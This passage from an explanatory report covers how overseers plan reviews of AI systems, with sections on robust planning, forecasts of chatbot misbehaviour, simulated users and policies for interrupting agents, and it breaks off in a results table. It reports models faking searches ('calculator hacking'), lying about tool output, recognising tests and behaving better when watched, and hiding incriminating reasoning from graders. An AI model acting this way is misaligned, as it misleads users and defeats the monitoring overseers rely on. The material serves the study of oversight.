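Whether this matters to an overseer depends on where the errors come from. If a model update makes an AI more careless at everything, the harm rates for emails, deletions and purchases may all be near their upper limits together, and the robust equation is about right. If the errors are sampling noise in hundreds of separate estimates, some estimates will be too high and others too low. It is then so unlikely that every estimate is wrong in the harmful direction that planning for this case wastes reviews.

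The assumption also lets the worst case change from one step to the next, although the true probabilities may be fixed. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, prefer the fixed version on statistical grounds but find it hard to solve. They solve the changing version, which gives an upper limit on the cost in the fixed one, and prove that with discounting the gap between the two disappears as the horizon grows. Their policies depend only on the current state and time, so they cannot adapt to evidence about the true probabilities gathered along the way. Iyengar points out that a fixed rule is not the best response to probabilities that are unknown but constant. The robust equation also assigns no value to what reviews reveal about the harm rate.

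### How large to make the set

A wide set makes the planner cautious, and a narrow one may leave out the truth. Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui both build the set from records, and one of their measures of how far a candidate distribution $p$ is from the recorded frequencies $\hat p$ is relative entropy:

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}.$$

The distance is zero when $p$ and $\hat p$ agree, and it grows as data drawn from $p$ become easier to tell apart from data drawn from $\hat p$. The set contains every $p$ whose distance from $\hat p$ is below a limit, which is inversely proportional to the number of records. Suppose reviewers check 4,000 randomly chosen actions and find 16 harmful ones. The estimate is 0.4%, and the 95% set runs from about 0.2% to 0.6%. When there are many possible next states, Nilim and El Ghaoui advise against giving each probability its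 own interval, because the resulting policies can be very conservative.

If each of the 668 states has its own 95% confidence set, about 33 of the true distributions would lie outside their sets, so the sets don't give 95% confidence in the whole model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) instead draws a single confidence region around all the unknown parameters, and the planner chooses the probability that the region contains them all.

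Hansen and Sargent set the size differently. They plan as if an opponent could distort the model but incurred a penalty $\theta$ for each unit of relative entropy. A low penalty allows large distortions, and an infinite one gives ordinary planning. In a small model of monetary policy, the interest-rate rules they computed with lower penalties did worse than the ordinary rule when the model was correct but better once the distortions were large enough.

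Hansen and Sargent choose the penalty using the chance that a statistician with the available data would fail to tell the distorted model from the original. The planner should guard only against distortions that would be hard to detect with that data. With 4,000 reviews, a statistician choosing between harm rates of 0.4% and 0.6% would pick the wrong one about 18% of the time. Between 0.4% and 0.2%, the error rate would be about 12%. These error rates are high enough that a careful planner would keep both 0.2% and 0.6% in the set of possible harm rates. With 40,000 reviews, the error rate for 0.4% against 0.6% would be only about 0.2%, so if the estimate was still 0.4%, the planner could drop 0.6% from the set. Someone still has to decide how low the error rate must be before an alternative is dropped, but that is easier to argue about than a value of $\theta$.

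### Worst case or smallest regret

In the earlier review example, a review adds 1 to the loss, a missed harmful action adds 200, and the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. The table gives the expected loss per action for three policies.

| Policy | Loss if the rate is 0.2% | Loss if the rate is 0.6% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Review 25% at random | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
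| Review everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The worst-case rule still requires the overseer to review every action, even when random review is allowed. At a rate of 0.6%, each extra review saves 0.2 on average, so the worst case keeps improving until the overseer reviews them all.

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who argued in 1951 that the worst-case rule was too pessimistic. Under minimax regret, an overseer who must review either every action or none would review none, because the regret is then at most 0.2 per action, whereas reviewing every action has a regret of 0.6 if the rate is really 0.2%.

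If the overseer can review a random share $q$ of actions, the regret is $0.6q$ at the lowest harm rate and $0.2(1-q)$ at the highest. Raising $q$ increases the first and reduces the second, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal, at $q=0.25$. Regret is then at most 0.15 for every harm rate in the range. Reviewing a quarter of actions also produces new evidence about the harm rate, a benefit not included in this calculation.

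Planning for the worst case can mean less checking. Suppose the harm rate is known to be 0.6%, but reviewers may catch anywhere from 50% to 100% of the harmful actions they see. Reviewing everything could then cost as much as 1.6 per action, against 1.2 for reviewing nothing, so the worst-case rule is to review nothing. Barlevy makes a similar point about central banks. Early studies found that robust policies called for stronger reactions to news, and some economists took this for a general rule. But the robust policy can be to react less if a bank is unsure how large an effect its interest rate has, and to do nothing if it doesn't know the direction of the effect.

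### Objections to worst-case planning

Critics often complain that the worst-case rule is over-cautious and that its answer depends on an arbitrary set of models. In *Robust Control Made Simple*, Svensson (2000) uses a small model of inflation in which the worst case always lies on the boundary of the set. The choice of boundary then largely determines the policy, and very unlikely models can dominate it. The review example is an extreme case of this problem. The lower limit has no effect, and the worst-case policy is to review everything if the upper limit is 0.51% and nothing if it is 0.49%.

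Under minimax regret, the share of actions reviewed changes more gradually as the upper limit rises. With the lower limit still at 0.2%, the overseer reviews about 3% of actions when the upper limit is 0.51%, 25% when it is 0.6%, and 83% when it is 2%. The result still depends on the set, so an overseer who can't justify an upper limit of 0.6% can't justify reviewing 25% of actions either.

In reply to the charge of over-caution, Barlevy argues that people turn to worst-case planning when they cannot assign probabilities, and without probabilities nobody can say that the worst case is unlikely. Barlevy adds that a policy that does best in the worst case usually does nearly as well in similar cases. The charge of arbitrariness has less force when the situation determines the set of possibilities. In Barlevy's example, a hiker is a mile from a long straight road but has forgotten which way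 it lies, so every direction is possible. Most economic applications have no such natural limit, and Barlevy recommends excluding models that the data easily reject, as Hansen and Sargent do.

This is a good reply for an overseer who has no records, but 4,000 random reviews give an overseer some information about probabilities. Rates near 0.4% fit the data much better than rates near 0.6%, and the worst-case rule doesn't use that difference.

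The economist Christopher Sims raises a different objection in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). He argues that worst-case choices can violate the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you prefer one option whether or not some event happens, you should also prefer it when you don't know. In Iyengar's urn, someone who plans for the worst would rather bet on red, with a chance of one third, than on blue, where the chance could be as low as 22%. If both bets also pay out on green, the preference flips, because red or green could have a chance of only 56%, while blue or green has a chance of exactly 67%. This violates the principle, because the two bets pay the same if the ball is green and are unchanged if it isn't. Someone who chooses this way may accept a series of bets that together lose money for certain.

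Barlevy answers that many people do choose this way about urns, including some who have thought hard about it, and that whether to accept the principle is a matter of taste. It is harder to treat it as a matter of taste when the chooser is responsible for other people's safety, and Sims makes much the same point about central banks. He proposes keeping the worst-case calculation as a way to examine one's beliefs. In the review example, reviewing everything minimizes the expected loss only if the average harm rate, over everything the overseer thinks possible, is at least 0.5%. If the only possibilities were 0.2% and 0.6%, the overseer would have to give the higher rate a probability of at least 75%. An overseer who finds that absurd should not adopt the policy based on the worst case alone.

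Sims worried most about what the sets leave out. In monetary policy, he thought the biggest unknowns were whether inflation has lasting effects on output and how easily a central bank could lose control of prices when interest rates were near zero. The studies he reviewed allowed for errors in their models' coefficients, which he considered much less important. All assumed that output above its level at zero inflation was as bad as output below it, and all ignored the lower limit of zero on interest rates. He warned that calling such results robust could draw attention away from controversial or technically awkward questions. LQG design has the same weakness, because it handles random noise optimally but treats the actuator's strength as known.

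Part of the reply is that the method is not limited to convenient errors. A planner can put a finite list of very different models in the set, and Nilim and El Ghaoui show that computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the list. But someone has to think of the models first, and more data may not help. The range from 0.2% to 0.6% covers the sampling error in 4,000 reviews, but not the possibility that the AI misbehaves more when nobody is checking. Records made under the old policy contain no evidence about that response, so the planner can't use a confidence region or Hansen and Sargent's test to determine how large an error to allow for.

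## OpenAI's simulated deployments and their measured errors

OpenAI has published a study in which Williams and colleagues compare their forecasts of how often its chat models would misbehave with what the models did after release. The errors in these forecasts can help people decide how far to trust similar simulators. A planner also needs misbehaviour rates like these to decide what to review.

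### From old conversations to forecasts

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They pick messages at random from users' conversations with the current model, delete everything after each one, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The users' messages are real, so the simulator only has to imitate the conditions in which the model works, such as its settings and tools.

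An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour missing from the researchers' list. The researchers add what it finds, write grading instructions for each category, and then stop changing them. Another AI model grades the replies, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast. After release, the same grader scores the new model's replies to real users. If the grader misses a third of cases both times, both rates will be too low, but the forecast can still look accurate.

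The study covered four versions of GPT-5 and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Eleven of the 20 categories were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine were other behaviours, such as inventing a tool's output.

Most of the forecasts were retrospective, but the researchers fixed those for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulator and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. OpenAI calls these forecasts "pre-registered" in its announcement, but the second set was registered after the release.

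### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three releases, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies, but produced extremist content in fewer than five. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulator's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

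The simulator did better at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with a standard OpenAI test, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a rate of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulator got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the standard test in 7 (54%). Three of the standard test's six misses were for extremist content, where the models gave no unsafe replies to the test prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulator was right in nine of ten and the standard test in seven of ten.

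Williams and colleagues' main registered hypothesis was that the simulator would forecast better than assuming every rate stays the same. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulator was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the actual counts would be if the forecast were right, and common categories affect it most. The simulator lost the most on made-up facts, which it forecast at 127 per 100,000 when GPT-5.2's rate had been 268 and GPT-5.4's turned out to be 322. It gained almost as much on lying about tools, where the rate rose from 65 to 207 and the forecast was 198. Without the made-up facts category, the simulator would have had the better average score.

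Across all 20 categories, the simulator's typical error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 1.75, compared with 1.80 for the no-change assumption. A forecast halfway between the two on the logarithmic scale would have been off by a factor of 1.74, which is hardly an improvement. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulator beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a no-change forecast necessarily has large errors where rates changed a lot, and an overseer does not know in advance which categories those will be.

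### Why the calculator-hacking forecast failed

The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their audit found it, so the method would have given a warning. But it was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in the period, and it is hard to judge from one success how many others an audit would miss.

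For GPT-5.4, the simulator forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and more than three times GPT-5.2's rate.

Either the old conversations or the simulated environment could have caused the error. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Write $r(X)$ for model $X$'s real rate and $r(X\to Y)$ for its simulated rate when it continues conversations from model $Y$. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

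$$\frac{r(X)}{r(X\to Y)}=\frac{r(X)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X\to Y)}.$$

In the first factor, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond noise comes from the environment. In the second, only the conversations differ. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error.

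Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the system that serves users, which they have since corrected. Tools are harder to simulate, because a coding agent may call hundreds of them in one session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. They therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. To make these realistic, they gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

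OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its staff. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. The result depends on the judge, and sessions can look real even if misbehaviour occurs in them too rarely or too often. OpenAI also compared the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour, which were just about within each other's margins of error.

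OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with one of the old model and reports the relative change, so errors that affect both simulations equally can cancel. An overseer could forecast the new model's real rate by multiplying the old model's real rate by that change. For GPT-5.4, this correction would have reduced the typical error only from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39 in the nine categories of forbidden content with published figures.

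By June 2026, the median error from the environment was a factor of 1.2. This measures how well the simulator reproduces the behavior of a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting the behavior of a new one. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulator too much since making them.

### What the miss would do to a review team

Suppose a team investigates every case of calculator hacking in ten million replies, spending 15 minutes on each. The forecast implies 170 cases, or about 43 hours of work. There would actually be 3,520 cases, which would take 880 hours, or 22 weeks for one full-time reviewer. A team staffed for the forecast would get through less than 5% of them. If the team had instead assumed no change from GPT-5.2, it would have planned for 1,100 cases, almost a third of the actual number.

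Forecast errors would affect a team much less if it handled all 20 categories. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 add up to 1,222 flags per 100,000 replies, and the actual rates add up to 1,444, only 18% more, because forecasts that were too high partly offset those that were too low. An overseer who doubts the individual forecasts can therefore train reviewers to work across categories.

The forecast error could also reverse the decision about what to review. Under the break-even rule from the earlier review example, the forecast and the actual rate lead to opposite decisions if a case of misbehaviour does between about 2,800 and 59,000 times as much harm as a review costs. Calculator hacking is probably not that harmful. But if a case did 20,000 times as much harm as a review costs, a planner relying on the forecast would review nothing, and the regret would be 6 per reply, compared with 0.2 in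 the earlier example.

Random checks after release would reveal the mistake quickly. In 20,000 randomly chosen replies, the chance of finding three or more cases is about 97% at the actual rate and 0.5% at the forecast rate. The team could then hire more reviewers or change the policy, as long as the model does not change its behaviour in response to the checks.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

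Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the forecast will be too optimistic. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

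| Setting | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

Ordinary tests are easy to recognize by their format, such as exam-style questions. When the model mistook real traffic for a test, the user was usually testing its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulated conversations contain the same user messages as real traffic, so it makes sense that the rates are close. But the rates are averages over everyday chats, and a model might still recognize the unusual situations in which it could do the most damage.

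The problem is harder to rule out for coding agents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results. It also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the grader relies on that reasoning, part of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour being harder to detect.

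### Simulated users compared with real people

Deployment simulation stops after one reply, because the user's next message would depend on what the new model wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts for chat. Long tasks may be different, and OpenAI recommends that tests of long-running agents match the length of real runs. Continuing a conversation requires a simulated user, and two studies from 2026 show how far simulated users can differ from people.

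Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders. A language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, on 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language models. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

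Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people. They gave all the details at once and rarely got angry when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour made the agent look worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following the role-playing instructions. Asking another model to act more like the real customers made some of its habits more human, but its success rates matched people's less well than before.

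Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the simulated user could move the agent's success rate by almost nine percentage points. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the shop tasks, chosen so that the agent's success with simulated users was spread evenly from 0% to 100%. On these tasks the agent averaged 50% with simulated users and 45% with Americans. The averages were close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users.

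Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to the kind of selection bias that causes the optimizer's curse. Seshadri and colleagues classified each task by difficulty from five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. This bias can't explain why the gap was larger for some people than others. Averaged across difficulty levels, it was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group.

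Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failed conversations with simulated users, but only 24% of those with people. Real customers more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. An overseer who relied on the simulation might therefore spend too much time checking the agent's actions and too little confirming what the customer wanted.

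Each study had people talk to only one agent, so neither shows whether simulated users would rank two agents in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

### What old conversations cannot show

A simulation can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in a fraction $p$ of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ simulated replies is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance requires about $3/p$ replies. To have that chance of appearing in 100,000 simulated replies, a failure must occur about 3 times per 100,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. OpenAI puts the detection limit of its own experiments at one case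 in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the rates for the uneven sampling. This helps only if the developer knows which conversations are risky, and it cannot reveal a failure that depends on a tool that none of the old conversations used.

Old conversations also become less representative as people change how they use AI. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts still gave a rough idea of which failures were common. But the errors in the six categories most closely tied to tool use were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories, probably because WildChat contains few tasks that involve tools.

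A new oversight policy poses a different problem, because all the conversations took place under the old one. If a company starts blocking certain replies, users may reword their requests, and the model may change its behaviour. In a post about metagaming, OpenAI warns that a model that behaves well only because it believes it is being monitored would behave well only where it believes this. Manual review confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies.

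An overseer could replay the same conversations with and without a notice about the new monitoring. The comparison would show how the model reacts to the notice, but not how later versions would adapt to the policy. Developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and try to improve the model's results on them. OpenAI warns that this could keep selecting for models that misbehave only when they correctly judge that nobody is monitoring them.

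## Deciding when to interrupt a language-model agent

OpenAI's simulator predicts how often a model will misbehave over many thousands of replies. An overseer watching an agent in the middle of a task has to decide whether to interrupt that one run now. Past runs are a poor guide because each has only one ending, so nobody knows whether an interrupted agent would have recovered by itself, or whether stepping in would have helped an agent that was left to continue.

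Simple success counts are misleading because they don't show what would have happened without an interruption. Suppose an overseer interrupts every run that looks bad, and half of the interrupted runs end well. The interruptions may have rescued all of those runs, or the same runs might have succeeded anyway.

### Estimating one policy from another's records

Off-policy evaluation tries to fill in the missing outcomes from records made under a different policy. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, give the example of health care, where doctors learn how patients did on the treatment they received but not on the alternatives. For an overseer, let record $i$ contain the state of the run $s_i$, the overseer's action $a_i$, and the outcome $r_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The old policy took action $a_i$ with probability $b(a_i\mid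 s_i)$, and the new policy $g$ would take action $g(s_i)$. Importance sampling estimates the new policy's success rate as

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IS}}(g)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1[a_i=g(s_i)]}{b(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i .$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two policies agree on the action and 0 if they don't. This is the same weighting by which one harmful action counted as 500 at a 0.2% sampling rate.

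The weights are a problem when the old policy rarely took the action the new policy takes. Suppose the new policy always hands the task to a stronger model, which would succeed 60% of the time, and the overseer has 10,000 records. The last two columns give standard errors in percentage points.

| Chance that the old policy handed over | Weight per record | Usable records | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
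|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 24.5 | 15.8 |
| 0% | undefined | 0 | no estimate | no estimate |

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction $\hat r$ of the outcome and uses the weighted records only to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(g)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(s_i,g(s_i))+\frac{\mathbf 1[a_i=g(s_i)]}{b(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

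For the table, the model predicts a success rate of 50% everywhere, 10 points too low. The estimate is still right on average because the correction makes up the difference. It also varies less than an estimate that weights the whole outcome, because the weights multiply only the prediction's errors. Predicting the true 60% rate exactly would hardly help further, since each handover's success would still depend partly on luck.

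The doubly robust estimate gets its name from how its errors combine, since its bias is the product of the error in the model and the error in the recorded probabilities. If the model is 10 points off and the recorded probabilities are 10% too high, the doubly robust estimate is off by only about 0.9 points, compared with 10 points for predicting from the model alone and about 5.5 for importance sampling. Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine classification datasets, revealing only one randomly chosen outcome for each example. The model-based estimates had a much larger bias than the other two, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than importance sampling.

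The weights grow with the length of the run, because the analyst multiplies the probability ratios for every step. If the old policy interrupted at random with a 10% chance at each of 50 steps, only about one run in 194 would finish without an interruption. To evaluate a policy that never interrupts, the analyst would count each of those runs 194 times. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the doubly robust correction to such sequences by applying it at each step, from the last to the first. They point out that even with a perfect model, the estimate has a large variance if the environment is very random.

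These calculations concern the overseer's choices, which are few. Replacing the agent is harder to evaluate because the agent's actions are text. A model has a tiny probability of writing any particular long reply, and *OTROPE* (2026) notes that this makes the ratios between two models' probabilities highly unstable.

### Actions the old policy never took

If the old policy never handed over in some kind of state, no weighting can make up for the missing records. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) defines the required condition, full support, as $b(a\mid s)>0$ for every action $a$ that the new policy might take in state $s$. An overseer who interrupts exactly when a failure score exceeds 0.7 violates this condition everywhere, because there are no records of the agent continuing above the threshold or being interrupted below it.

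Such records still contain a little information. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases close to a boundary, where the old policy treated nearly identical cases differently. Comparing runs that scored 0.69 with runs that scored 0.71 could help the overseer decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but it provides no information about runs at 0.95. Analysts sometimes drop the cases without support, which makes the estimate more stable. But *DOLCE* (2025) warns that this changes the population the estimate describes, and the dropped cases may be the ones that matter.

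An overseer can avoid the problem by planning in advance to ignore some alarms at random. For example, ignoring one in 20 would give each ignored alarm a manageable weight of 20. Some real failures would get through, so this method suits an agent that wastes money better than one that might delete a database.

### The value of intervening

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, got the missing outcomes by running the alternatives in environments that a program can reset. They chose a decision point in a recorded run and replayed the recorded actions from the start to reach it, discarding any replay that departed from the original. They then let the agent continue from that point in one copy and intervened in another, usually by handing over to an expert. They didn't need to run the option of quitting because they defined its value as zero.

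Let $Q_a(h)$ be the expected utility of taking action $a$ after history $h$, with costs included. The value of intervention $i$ is its advantage over continuing:

$$\tau_i(h)=Q_i(h)-Q_{\text{continue}}(h).$$

A failure score helps estimate the value of continuing, but not the value of handing over. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and that a handover subtracts 0.05. Two runs each have an 82% chance of failing, so continuing is worth −0.64 in both. In the first, the agent has lost its way and an expert would succeed 90% of the time, so handing over is worth 0.75. In the second, the agent has done something that is hard to undo and the expert would succeed only 5% of the time, so handing over is worth −0.95 and the overseer should quit.

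If the two kinds of run are equally common, an overseer who can tell them apart gets 0.375 per run on average. An overseer who sees only the failure score must treat both kinds the same way. Quitting both gives 0, handing both over gives −0.10, and continuing both gives −0.64, so this overseer gets at least 0.375 less per run than the first, even though the score is exactly right.

The value of intervening can be positive even when quitting would be better. For example, if the expert has a 40% chance of succeeding, a handover is worth −0.25, which is 0.39 more than continuing but less than quitting.

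### Changing what the monitor predicts

The main tests used ALFWorld, a collection of simulated household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The agents were two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the expert was a planning program built into the environment. The monitor took 26 features of the run so far, including the step number, the type of action and the agent's stated confidence, and reduced them to one number. Two thresholds on that number determined whether to continue, hand over to the expert or quit.

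Zhang and colleagues then changed only the label that the monitor learned to predict. Regret averaged 0.513 per decision when the monitor predicted failure and 0.094 when it predicted the utility of handing over. Predicting the utility of continuing gave 0.451, so using a finer label than yes-or-no does not explain the improvement. Predicting $\tau$ gave 0.152, probably because a single difference cannot show when to quit. A monitor that predicted both utilities separately did best, at 0.069.

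Regret here means how much worse an action did than the one that turned out best, and a single lucky run could make the wrong action look best. To check for this, the researchers repeated the runs five times from 72 of the decision points. The best action changed at only three of them, and the advantage of a monitor trained on intervention outcomes stayed almost the same.

Poorly chosen thresholds explain part of the failure score's regret. In some runs, the researchers had as few as four decision points for setting them. If the thresholds had been chosen in hindsight, using the test outcomes, the failure score's regret would have been 0.275. A single score trained on intervention outcomes still had lower regret, at 0.229, without using hindsight.

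Better calibration did not reduce regret. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the runs that score 0.7 go on to fail. Platt scaling, a standard correction, cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. The correction changes the scores but not the order of the runs, so any threshold on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one that selects the same runs. Among runs with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best for 46% and quitting for 48%, and the two groups were mixed all along the scale. Calibration can still matter for an overseer who uses a fixed threshold or puts the probability directly into a cost formula, as the break-even rule in the review example does.

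The gain also depends on the expert being able to finish the task. The gain remained when the researchers replaced up to 40% of the expert's steps with random ones. When the expert took only two or three steps and then stopped, a single score trained on handover outcomes did no better than the failure score, but the monitor that predicted both utilities still beat it.

Results on the other benchmarks were weaker. The table compares a policy based on the failure score with one that uses all the features and learns from intervention outcomes.

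| Benchmark | Intervention | Regret with failure score | Regret with intervention training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Expert finishes the task | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | Three correct steps | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Same model tries again | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | Same model tries again | 0.436 | 0.417 |

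The HotpotQA difference is within the margin of error. The gains may be small because having a model check its own answer is a weak intervention. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results as if every check had produced the right answer, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, but the gain on HotpotQA barely changed.

Interrupting an agent can ruin a run that would have succeeded. If interruption rescues a fraction $r$ of the runs that would have failed and ruins a fraction $d$ of those that would have succeeded, it raises the success rate only when the failure rate without interruption is above $d/(r+d)$. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) counted both effects by pairing runs with and without intervention. In one test on HotpotQA, the intervention rescued 7 runs and ruined 11. Another agent failed 85.3% of the time, above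 its estimated threshold of 74%, and interrupting it helped or made no difference.

### A test on 300 new tasks

A live test has no second copy of the run, and each decision affects the monitor's next input. Zhang and colleagues trained their policies on replayed runs, froze them, and used them on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. When a policy handed off a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took over. Utility is 1 for success or −1 for failure, minus 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step.

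| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Act on failure score | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Act on intervention training | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Quit at once | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

The policy trained on intervention outcomes handed over tasks less often than the one based on the failure score (35% versus 48%) and succeeded more often (45% versus 37%). It also did better than handing every task to GPT-5.4, which failed at 60% of them.

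The policy was only 0.030 better on the researchers' measure, though, than quitting every task at the first decision, and they give no margin of error for that difference. If the penalty for failure had been 11% higher, quitting at once would have been better, although a policy trained with that penalty would presumably quit more often. The test also can't separate the benefit of better handovers from that of better-timed quitting. Much stronger agents fail less often than these small agents and probably in different ways, so little can be inferred about them from the 45% and 35%.

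Collecting the training data took about twice as long as running the agent to the end once from each decision point. In a separate experiment with four possible actions, running just a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where predictions were least certain, kept 92% of the gain.

### How well AI supervisors choose an intervention

A policy that only chooses between continuing, handing over and quitting leaves the expert to work out what to do. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI supervisors could choose the corrective action themselves. The agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries and recalling faulty products. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far but was not told whether the run would fail. It could replace one pending action per run with another.

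To score an intervention, a program restored the state just before it and checked that every earlier observation matched the original byte for byte. The same agent then continued five times from the supervisor's action and five times, as a placebo, from its own original action. The score was the difference between the two success rates. The placebo was needed because some agents recover when they get another try. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

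The test had 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. The net score averages over all 87 runs and subtracts 5 points for each intervention.

| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Gain on failing runs (points) | Successful runs interrupted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
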